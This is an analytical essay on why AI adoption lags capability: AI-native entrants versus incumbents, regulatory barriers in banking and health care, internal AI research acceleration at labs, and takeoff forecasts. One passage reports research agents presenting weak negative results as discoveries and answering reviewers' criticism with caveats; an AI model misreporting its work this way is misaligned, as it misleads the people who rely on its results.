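The startups that generative AI makes easier to launch may not be serious competitors to incumbents. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, examined more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a site where people announce and vote on new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT, mostly because of solo founders. But those founders engaged less with their products after launch, and teams still had a larger share of the highest-ranked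 ones.

### Who is getting the customers

None of the studies of entry measures market share. The best available figures come from companies with a stake in the software market.

Ramp's *AI-native software is quickly climbing the ranks* (2026) uses payments by Ramp's business customers. In sales software, the share of customers paying for AI-native products rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points in a year, while the share paying for incumbents' products fell by 0.3 points. In product analytics, AI-native products gained 17 points and incumbents lost 4.5. The gains were much larger than the losses, so many customers probably bought a new tool and kept the old one. Incumbents still received over 70 percent of the spending in both categories, and nearly 83 percent in business intelligence.

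Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* shows that AI-native companies' success against incumbents varies widely by type of software. Menlo, which invests in Anthropic, estimates that AI-native companies receive 96 percent of what businesses spend on AI for coding. Incumbents receive 68 percent of AI spending in human resources, 88 percent in data science and 91 percent in IT, and their share has grown since last year.

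The 96 percent includes the AI developers' own coding agents, which received $24 billion of the $34 billion that Menlo estimates was spent on AI coding. Other AI-native companies received only about a quarter of the total. The figure also covers only spending on AI, not all spending on software development. Menlo estimates that 55 percent of the growth in AI spending came from new budgets rather than existing budgets for software or labor, so a new company can dominate a new kind of product while incumbents lose very little.

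There is no comparable evidence that AI-native firms have taken noticeable market share from incumbents in insurance, banking, hospitals or most other services. That isn't surprising yet, because many of these firms are only two or three years old.

### What incumbents can keep or copy

Rike and Buchanan recall in *Where Are the Killer AI-Native Application Companies?* (2026) that six months earlier, prominent analysts expected AI companies to quickly displace established software vendors. Instead, Salesforce, SAP and others rebuilt their products around AI and bought smaller companies for the technology they lacked. These incumbents had their customers' data and trust, and enough money to make acquisitions.

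Incumbents can also buy much of the technology that makes an AI-native firm attractive. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG loaded 200,000 pages of its own records on moving clients between software systems into an AI assistant that anyone can buy from SAP. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, reports that coding errors fell by half and consultants said they saved about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's age was an advantage here, because a new competitor could buy the same assistant but would not have the records. However, KPMG used AI to help its consultants and did not change the structure of the firm.

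Customers are becoming somewhat freer to leave. In Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), a survey of technology buyers, 55 percent of software contracts had historically run for 25 to 36 months. The figure is now 25 percent, and contracts of 13 to 24 months are the most common. If every customer has a three-year contract, a newcomer can compete for only a third of them each year. With two-year contracts it can compete for half. (Its own customers can leave sooner too.)

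Physical work also protects incumbents, because new firms still need people to do it. One start-up in the field experiment provided services at customers' premises. It replaced the work of its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a chain of AI modules, but it could grow only as fast as it found people to visit customers. This need for workers may be why applications to start transport and manufacturing businesses have fallen since 2022, while those in professional services have risen by 46 percent. ChatGPT's release also slightly reduced the number of construction and manufacturing firms founded in the areas of China with AI patents.

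### Suppliers that compete and customers that wait

Bena and colleagues classified the AI-native start-ups in their sample by how much they depended on other companies' models. Only 5 percent had low dependence, and 1.3 percent were building core models or infrastructure themselves. The companies that supply these models also sell finished products, so a start-up's main supplier can release a competing product without having to pay another company for the model. Menlo estimates that AI developers' share of business spending on AI rose from 50 to 69 percent in a year.

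Beliūnas expects AI developers to absorb any product that appeals to customers mainly because it improves whenever their models do. The start-ups he thinks will survive, such as the legal AI company Harvey, handle regulated work with many steps and hold their customers' records or answer for the results. They would survive by acquiring the same protections that incumbents have.

Competition from AI developers hurts start-ups but doesn't necessarily lengthen the deployment lag. If Anthropic takes business from an old software vendor, AI has still spread through selection, because Anthropic is an entrant just as a start-up would be. The competition would lengthen the lag if it led investors to stop funding start-ups in industries that the developers then never entered.

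Slow customers are probably a bigger problem. In Bena and colleagues' sample, 57 percent of AI-native start-ups build AI into products for particular industries or workflows. When such a start-up sells claims software to the old insurer, it still faces the insurer's inertia, because it has to wait for the lawyers to approve the purchase and the claims director to reorganize her department.

The alternative is to compete with the insurer for its policyholders. Some AI-native firms already sell a finished service. HCAMag reports that the staffing gap was largest in service industries, including health care and media, where AI-native firms had about 30 percent of the headcount of comparable firms. The AI-native firms' products perform work such as tutoring and customer support. These firms best fit the argument that new firms can bypass incumbents, provided they can get the licenses and capital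 their industry requires.

### Software and banking

The difference between an open industry and a guarded one shows up faintly in Gallacher's data. His simple regression predicts how much applications should have grown in each sector given its exposure to AI:

| Sector | AI exposure index | Growth predicted from exposure | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 44% | 7% |
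| Professional and technical services | 1.71 | 39% | 46% |
| Information, including software publishing | 1.11 | 30% | 38% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | 22% | 32% |

Finance is the most exposed sector but had almost the least growth among the exposed ones. Licensing could explain this, but so could interest rates, since applications in real estate, which is also sensitive to rates, grew by only 6 percent. Health care is a reason not to read too much into the table, because it is heavily regulated and still grew faster than predicted, perhaps because most applicants want to open a small practice or a home care agency rather than a hospital.

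A new software company can grow quickly because it can rent computing by the hour, release an unfinished product and fix it as customers complain. If it starts with 0.1 percent of a market of constant size and doubles its sales every year, it will have 10 percent in under seven years.

A new bank needs a regulator's permission to take deposits, and it needs capital to absorb losses on its loans. Suppose it must hold $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, and earns a profit of $1 a year on that $100. If it keeps all of its profit, its capital and lending can each grow by 10 percent a year. If AI made it efficient enough to double its profit, it could grow by 20 percent a year, and would take about 25 years to get from 0.1 to 10 percent of the market. Investors can speed this up by supplying more capital, but each additional $100 of lending still requires another $10. Lovable faced no such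 rule, which is partly why it could quadruple its revenue in eight months.

Mistakes are also more serious for a bank. Broca's AI can refund a customer without human approval. A bank whose AI wrongly refuses a thousand mortgages may have to explain each refusal to a regulator or a court, so it has good reason to keep people checking decisions that a software company would automate. Employing those people would reduce an AI-native bank's cost advantage over an old one.

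New firms can partly avoid these barriers by working with an incumbent. A start-up can run the lending software while an established bank holds the deposits and the license. That is much quicker than founding a bank, but the established bank remains responsible to its regulator, so its managers decide how much the AI may do.

Hospitals are even harder to replace, because a competitor needs buildings, equipment and licensed staff, and in many American states it also needs official approval to build. But AI-native firms can take over billing, scheduling and note-taking, which are separate enough for a hospital to buy from outside. Menlo estimates business spending on AI applications for health care at $3.7 billion, about a ninth of the figure for coding. A start-up could grow very large doing this work without changing how doctors diagnose patients.

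## Whether slow adoption gives society usable time

Hospitals and banks are hard to replace. If they are also slow to change, people may keep making most of these organizations' decisions for years after AI could. Kapoor and colleagues think slower change can give society valuable time. How valuable that time is depends on which effects of AI require organizations like these to adopt it, and on whether anybody uses the time.

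### Which effects wait for adoption

An old insurer that keeps its two thousand claims handlers delays both the loss of their jobs and its own dependence on AI. Once it has dismissed the handlers, and the last people who know how to assess a claim have retired, it can't easily switch the AI off if it finds a serious fault. Job losses and dependence both grow with the share of work that AI does, so inertia delays them almost by definition.

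Slow adoption may increase the danger from cyberattacks. An insurer that takes two years to approve a claims product may take just as long to approve an AI tool that finds holes in its own software. Somebody who wants to break into its computers needs only a capable model and a target, and doesn't have to wait for approval.

An AI developer can also speed up its own research while all of its customers work as they did before.

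| Effect | Who has to use AI first | Do slow incumbents delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large job losses | Many employers, or entrants that take their customers | Yes |
| Dependence on AI in essential services | Most hospitals, banks or utilities | Yes |
| A new AI-designed drug | One drug company | Only if that company is slow |
| A cyberattack or weapon made with AI's help | One small group | No, and slow defenders make it worse |
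| Faster AI research | One AI developer | Only by giving it less money or data |

Some effects on jobs can arrive while adoption is still low, as in Denmark, where small firms that used AI hired fewer people. Slow adoption also delays benefits along with harms. For example, a patient could die of sepsis that a good model would have caught had the hospital been using it.

### Faster research inside the laboratories

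Internal deployment is an AI developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for research and operations. The most detailed evidence of its effect on research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

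Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on it 1.9 times as fast as before. Other ways of analyzing the scores give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later speedup look larger than it is.

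In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures can both be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for the computing power to run it.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration and that other factors, such as hiring, caused the rest. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

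By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the lab. "End-to-end" means the whole process of producing a better model. Parts of that process are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 model came out, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and had sped up its launch schedule (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four Gemini 4 models released between October 13 and November 18. That count measures how often the company launches products, and four versions of one generation are weak evidence of the pace of the underlying research.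 The October report is better evidence, though it can't cover anything that changed afterward.

The difference between the two companies may come from how they measured progress, or Anthropic may get more out of its models. Google is also much older and larger than Anthropic, so organizational inertia could explain some of the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Engineering without judgment

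Benchmarks mostly test tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested something closer to a whole research project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an AI agent the main question, but not the findings, from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

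The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as discoveries. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the work, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

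The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model went much the same way, so the first model's quirks probably don't explain the result.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic reported in June that Claude could match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals. A laboratory can work considerably faster if people choose the experiments and AI does most of the work of running them.

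It is less clear whether AI development can keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI agents' poor research judgment could plausibly be one, if people can't supply enough judgment to keep thousands of agents usefully busy.

Slow adoption elsewhere did not prevent the acceleration at Anthropic, which happened over roughly the same year in which the share of American businesses using AI rose only from about 17 to 25 percent.

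### Whether slow customers slow the developers

Established firms could still slow AI research by buying less AI, because developers depend on revenue, or the prospect of it, to pay for computing power.

Suppose a developer would triple its spending on computing every year if sales went well, but can only double it because customers are slow to adopt. It would then take nearly five years, instead of three, to reach 27 times its current spending. Research would probably be delayed by less than those nearly two years, since better methods also improve models, but the delay could still matter.

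There was little sign of such a squeeze in early 2026. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. Revenue could accelerate even though most firms used AI only lightly, because a few kinds of customer spend a great deal. Menlo, for example, estimates business spending on AI for coding, a fast-moving activity, at $34 billion.

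AI spending has run well ahead of AI revenue. 鲍 reports in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注* that Google was spending about $200 billion on data centers and related equipment in 2026. In August the company's AI strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, said that AI revenue could not yet support the industry's capital spending. He called recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind that spending and warned of an "air pocket", in which companies spend the money but the revenue doesn't arrive. TNW describes this as spending enormous sums on a capability that does not yet exist.

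In the short run, this makes developers less dependent on ordinary customers, because investors are paying for what AI might do later. It also makes their funding more fragile. Slow adoption would be an obvious reason for investors to lose patience, and the money for new data centers could then shrink quickly. Google could carry on for some time with profits from advertising, but a developer with no other business would have to cut back sooner.

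Slow adoption might delay AI research, but the delay is too uncertain to plan around. It would depend on investor sentiment, and a single industry that adopted AI eagerly could prevent it.

### Whether developers need customers' data

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues for a second link between adoption and research. He thinks AI gets good at what it can practice, and that most jobs leave no record to practice on. Programmers left an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself, but for negotiation or running a company there is mostly commentary. Reed compares training on that commentary to teaching a chess program with chess commentary instead of games.

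Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An AI confined to a data center could improve its scores on a management test for years without learning whether it was becoming a better manager. Some of the information it needs doesn't exist until customers react to a real product. If he is right, superintelligence across all fields has to wait for AI to spread through the economy, and the insurer's slowness gives society more time before even the most extreme outcomes.

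There are two problems with relying on this. First, developers may need some customers in each field, but they don't need most of them. Two eager insurers could supply years of practice at settling claims even if the other two hundred did nothing. Reed also expects developers might enter industries themselves to get what they need. Second, AI can practice some dangerous skills entirely on computers, including breaking into software and much of AI research, so Reed's argument is less reassuring about an AI that can shut down a hospital's computers than about one that can run a country.

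### Public institutions are slow too

Extra time is useful only if institutions act before it runs out. Measured from the day AI can do a kind of work, the usable time is

deployment lag − response lag

where the response lag is the time until the relevant laws, inspectors or safety measures actually work.

Structural inertia theory gives reason to expect regulators and courts to take a long time to respond. They have to treat similar cases alike and account for their decisions, and according to the theory, these qualities make an organization hard to change. Competition can't do much to shorten the lag, because although a new insurer can take customers from a slow one, nobody can found a rival insurance regulator.

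*AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence from public-interest organizations. It draws on interviews in spring 2025 with 15 AI experts and technology leaders, mostly at environmental organizations. Their organizations used AI mainly for routine work and analysis. Individual employees had adopted it, but scattered data, too few specialists, dependence on vendors, inertia and ethical concerns had kept it from becoming common practice. These organizations were not regulators, but an inspectorate that can't hire specialists or combine its data would struggle to check an insurer's AI, and those problems are common in government.

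Governments can sometimes act quickly. The June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models took effect within hours. But an order to stop is much simpler than a system for deciding which automated refusals are fair.

Courts usually can't rule on a harm until somebody has suffered it and sued. If hardly any insurers let AI refuse claims, courts will see hardly any cases about it. Slow adoption therefore delays the courts' response along with the deployment, and gives them almost no usable time. The same is true of a legislature that waits for evidence of harm.

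Suppose a legislature ignores automated claims until AI settles 10 percent of them, then needs four years to pass a law and two more to staff an inspectorate. The table uses the earlier model of adaptation and selection, with a growth advantage of 0.2 for entrants, and treats the deployment lag as ending when AI settles half of all claims.

| How AI spreads | AI settles 10% | Inspectorate ready | AI settles 50% | Usable time |
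|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only entrants use it | Year 12 | Year 18 | Year 23 | 5 years |
| Incumbents also convert 5% of their remaining work a year | Year 1.6 | Year 7.6 | Year 7 | None (about 7 months late) |
| Incumbents wait until AI reaches 10%, then convert 25% a year | Year 12 | Year 18 | Year 14 | None (4 years late) |

If the legislature had started on the first day, the inspectorate would have been ready in year 6, which in all three cases is before AI settled half the claims. In the third case, the inspectorate would have been eight years early instead of four years late. But a legislature that starts early is writing rules for a practice that barely exists, and might get them wrong.

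Slow adoption by customers gives society no extra time to deal with AI research inside laboratories, where recognizing a problem can take months. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, set at the point where AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August 2026, the company said publicly that the speed-up was still less than twofold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

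METR published that judgment 16 weeks after July 15. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks bring about as much progress as seven months used to. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did no harm this time.

### Unused capability

Slow adoption could also leave society worse prepared. While firms put off using AI, the models keep improving, and the gap between what AI could do and what firms use it for grows. AI researchers often call this unused capability an overhang. If an event such as a recession or a rival's sudden success then pushes many firms to adopt AI at once after a decade of delay, they will install the latest models, with ten years of improvements that few people have experience using.

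The third case in the table, where AI's share of claims rises from a tenth to half in under two years, shows how this could happen. Handlers who might have left gradually over a decade would lose their jobs and look for similar work at about the same time. If insurers had instead let AI settle claims for broken windows early on, they and their regulator would have learned from its mistakes while those mistakes still cost little.

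A large overhang of unused AI capability may already exist, since AI's performance on freelance projects has improved far more than the number of firms using AI has grown. But some of that capability isn't usable yet, because the best models still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, and work that AI would have done badly doesn't add to the overhang.

The best reply is that unused capability doesn't remove the work of reorganizing. AT&T had switching machines as good as its operators by about 1917, but in 1940 two fifths of its telephones still had no automatic service. The company couldn't get the full benefit at once because its engineers had to convert one exchange after another. If insurers all decided to reorganize in the same year, they would also compete for the same specialists, which would slow most of them down. The inertia that lets unused capability build up should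 therefore also spread out the effects of using it.

This reply gets weaker as AI gets better at reorganizing firms. If AI can connect the databases, draft the procedures and take over a claims handler's job as it stands, insurers that wait ten years may be able to change in one year. Slow adoption would be most dangerous if inertia held firms back while the models were mediocre but no longer did once the models were excellent. A gradual transition would be safer than that, even if it started sooner.

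Public institutions could reduce the surprise by tracking what AI can do instead of waiting to see how firms use it. For example, an insurance regulator could run new models on old claims every year and publish how often they wrongly refuse a claim. But it could only test the models it had access to. METR itself worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

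## How adoption delays change takeoff forecasts

An insurance regulator that tests new models every year still has to guess when insurers will start using them. Published forecasts offer limited help, because most predict when AI will gain certain capabilities rather than when companies will adopt it.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, forecast how quickly AI would improve around the human level. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, models what automation would do to the world economy. The AI 2027 scenario and its updates date milestones inside AI companies, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast effects on society. They treat adoption in very different ways:

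| Forecast | Quantity | Delay for adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Years from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them | None, apart from up to a year inside the word "readily" |
| *GATE* | Growth of output, investment and automation | None for reorganizing firms by default |
| AI 2027 and updates | Dates when AI could replace coders, then all experts | None outside the laboratory |
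| AI as Normal Technology | Effects on the economy and society | Decades |

### What "readily" includes

In Davidson's model, more computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which speeds up progress by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms. The model defines AI as able to "readily" do a task if organizations would profit from changing their workflows to use it and could finish within a year by making the change a priority. If an insurer would need four years to reorganize around an AI claims system, AI can't yet readily handle claims under this definition. A forecaster who adds those four years to Davidson's date therefore counts some of that reorganization twice.

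Davidson's model mostly assumes that people use AI as soon as it exists. Across 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years. Davidson then lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for slow deployment in AI research, the time people need to move to new work, and tasks such as gathering data. He also gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden jump in capability. The two adjustments nearly canceled out at the median, which rose to 3 years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20.

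The model also gives a rough upper limit on how much slow adoption could slow the growth of AI capability. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 5 years. If AI companies kept improving their models but nobody used them for real work, it would last about 12 years, or 14 according to a table in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. Slow insurers could cause only part of that difference, because much of the speed-up comes from AI that does research. Davidson expects short delays there, since AI research and chip production have no customers to reassure and face fewer rules.

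Davidson's figures for economic growth depend much more on adoption. In the last year before AI could do every cognitive task, world output in the median simulation doubles every 0.7 years. He says this is too fast because the model leaves out delays.

Sarma and colleagues report that newer data on AI progress move the central date in models of this kind from about 2040 to about 2030. This revision concerns capability and doesn't change the assumption about adoption.

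### Growth without reorganization

In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and the extra output pays for more investment. In the default scenario, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, as noted in the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. That figure is almost certainly far too high, because 2027 is a few weeks away and only a quarter of American firms use AI at all.

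Users can add frictions to the model. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a version where workers have trouble moving between tasks, investors are unsure about AI, and developers don't capture all the benefits of their work. Growth is slower than in the default version, but it still reaches 12 percent a year by the time AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. East Asian economies grew about that fast at their twentieth-century peak.

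This is a weak test of organizational inertia, because none of these frictions makes a firm spend years redesigning a department. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE, lists adjustment costs among its components, but these make it expensive to invest quickly and don't represent the time a firm needs to reorganize. We also can't infer from growth at 40 percent automation when firms will reach that level.

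Slow adoption would also reduce annual growth during the transition. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold rise means growth of about 26 percent a year if it takes ten years, but only 0.8 percent a year if it takes 300.

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* compares its extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, to GATE, Davidson's model and AI 2027. More conventional estimates are around 1.5 percentage points of extra labor productivity growth a year. Slower adoption explains only part of the gap. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, for example, assumes partial adoption. It estimates that AI could affect 15 percent of American GDP over two decades, with labor-cost savings that might reach 40 percent, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity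 and Labor* (2026). If firms adopted the same tools twice as widely, they would save at most 40 percent on 30 percent of output, a one-time gain of 12 percent of GDP. Forecasts of explosive growth therefore depend on much more capable AI as well as faster adoption.

### Milestones inside the laboratory

The AI 2027 team's main milestone is now the "Automated Coder", which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made the team's forecasts slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027.

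The team now bases these dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without slowdowns such as those caused by government intervention. Its supplementary notes had previously implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. Dates based on this assumption aren't directly comparable with predictions of when AI will change the economy.

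Delays inside an AI company affect the forecast. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes the companies' engineers twice as fast at coding, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took eight months because engineers were slow to change how they worked, the Automated Coder would be 34 months away. Delays at companies outside the AI industry, such as insurers, would not change this calculation, even if they lasted ten years.

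Slow adoption can still distort the forecast indirectly, because the team also uses AI companies' revenue to estimate capability. The team guesses how much revenue a company will have when it reaches the milestone. If customers adopt AI more slowly than the team expects, the company will reach the milestone with less revenue, and this method will predict too late a date. The team gives more weight to engineers' speed than to revenue.

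### Both sides expect slow adoption for now

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until "strong AGI" exists, defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that the world of early 2029 would probably look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs. At the time, the three AI 2027 team members' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

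The statement grew out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Adoption figures for the next few years are therefore poor evidence for either side. If a third of firms use AI in 2028 and most of those use it lightly, that will roughly match what both sides expected.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. But they expect that building it will require feedback from real use, not just laboratory work, so slow adoption would delay the capability itself as well as its effects. AI 2027 forecasts that automated AI research will produce the capability before adoption. A single estimate of the deployment lag would hide this disagreement, because the two sides would measure the lag from different starting points.

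Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the limits on AI's power outside the AI, so in their account the adoption lag hardly depends on capability. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite view, that a sufficiently capable AI could solve its own deployment problems, and cite Davidson's model as a formal version of it. But Davidson's model assumes instant adoption, so it can't be evidence that adoption will be fast. Sarma and colleagues are more convincing when they say that resolving the dispute may take a theory, which nobody has yet, of how capable AI must be to overcome organizational and regulatory friction.

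### What surveys ask

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The system has to be on sale and beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, but nobody has to use it, so these are not deployment dates. It can even cost five times as much as the equivalent human labor, which would give most employers good reason not to use it.

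The dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Allowing for the other 20 percent moves the date by which experts think it more likely than not to around 2057. (This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly.)

The same panel also forecast AI's effects, giving on average a 35 percent chance that its impact by 2040 would be comparable to or greater than that of agriculture. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20 percent chance of the system that outperforms humans by 2039. Perhaps they think AI can transform society without beating professionals in every occupation, or perhaps they answered the questions separately. Either way, a forecaster who adds 30 years for adoption to 2050 would predict large effects in 2080, a date many of these experts would reject.

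Other sources are also limited to forecasting capability rather than adoption. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2116 as the year when full automation of labor would be feasible. FutureSearch likewise compares well-known forecasters by when they expect most cognitive labor to be "automatable".

Scott Alexander is unusual in forecasting the lag itself. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap lasts less than 3 years and a 50 percent chance that it lasts less than 10. He started from the roughly 20 years that personal computers took to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, then shortened this because AI has spread faster so far. He partly bases this on AI companies' revenue growing faster than computer companies'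 did, though revenue is weak evidence that organizations have reorganized. He attributes almost all of the chance of a gap longer than 10 years to regulation.

Alexander also gives a median estimate of about 4 years for AI to go from doing most knowledge work to surpassing the greatest human experts. If both of his medians are right, firms at the end of the 10-year gap will be using AI far more capable than the AI that started it.

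### A delay that shrinks as AI improves

The earlier model of adaptation and selection illustrates how long adoption delays could last. If incumbents never change, the ratio of new-style to old-style work grows at a rate equal to the entrants' growth advantage. For entrants to go from 1 percent to half of an industry's work, that ratio has to rise 99-fold, from 1:99 to 1:1. At a constant advantage of 0.2 a year, this takes ln(99)/0.2, or about 23 years.

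Now suppose better AI makes the advantage double every year, from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8 and so on. After T years, the ratio has grown by a factor whose logarithm is

0.2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

This equals ln(99) when T is about 4.1, so the delay falls from 23 years to about 4, even though old firms are as inert as before.

| Entrants' growth advantage | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| Stays at 0.2 | 23 |
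| Doubles every five years | 10 |
| Doubles every two years | 6.3 |
| Doubles every year | 4.1 |
| Doubles every year until it reaches 1 | 5.8 |
| Doubles every year until it reaches 0.4 | 12 |

Nobody has measured how entrants' advantage changes as AI improves, and the assumption that it doubles every year soon becomes unrealistic. By the fourth year the advantage would be 3.2, enough for a small entrant to grow about 25-fold in a year. A software company might briefly manage such growth, but an insurer would run out of capital. The last two rows of the table show the effect of such limits. If capital and licenses hold the advantage to 0.4, better AI still halves the delay but can't reduce it to 4 years.

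In the 4-year case, entrants have 7 percent of the work after three years and 43 percent after four. A forecaster who fitted a constant rate to the first year's data would expect a delay of about 16 years.

An adoption delay that changes over time affects the speed of takeoff as well as its date. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If firms always take six years to adopt what AI can do, the economic effects arrive in 2036 and 2041, so the economic takeoff lasts five years, as long as the capabilities takeoff. If the delay shrinks from six years to two, the effects arrive in 2036 and 2037, and the economic takeoff lasts one year. The *Takeoff speeds report* recognizes this possibility. Davidson's separate guess, that AI would take ten years to go from doing 20 percent of tasks to nearly all of them, implies that the delay gets longer instead. That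 could happen if the last tasks are in places like hospitals and courts.

### Why neither a fixed delay nor zero works

The length of a historical adoption lag depends on when one starts counting. AT&T took about 90 years to replace its operators, counting from the invention of the automatic switch, but about two decades to convert half its telephones once the machines were good enough. A forecaster who adds 90 years to the date when AI can do a job is therefore including decades when automatic switches weren't yet good enough to replace operators.

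Adoption also begins before the capability date. If AI can do nearly all office work in 2050, firms will have spent decades working with less capable AI by then. Some will have connected their databases and settled who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Adding the full time it took to electrify factories to 2050 would assume that firms had done none of this.

Adding a typical delay to a typical capability date can also produce a date that the forecaster doesn't expect. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI research accelerates, and capable AI arrives in 2030 and helps firms adopt it within 3 years. In the other, progress is slow, capable AI arrives in 2045, and firms take 15 years to adopt it. Large effects then come in 2033 or 2060. Adding the average delay to the average capability date gives mid-2046, which is more than a decade from either date.

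Setting the delay to zero is no better. GATE's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 shows how quickly that assumption can produce errors. Even if AI rewrote the old insurer's software as fast as it rewrote Bun, the insurer would still need about two years for the rest of its reorganization, and its customers still couldn't easily switch to a new company until their policies expired. Zero is a reasonable approximation only for uses that need no reorganization, and perhaps for some work inside AI companies.

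### Rules for forecasters

1. **Say which takeoff the forecast is about.** "Takeoff in 2036" could mean that AI surpasses people in a laboratory or that the economy starts to double every few years. "AI will settle half of American home insurance claims by 2036 if regulators allow automated refusals" tells readers what would count as a success and what the forecast takes for granted.

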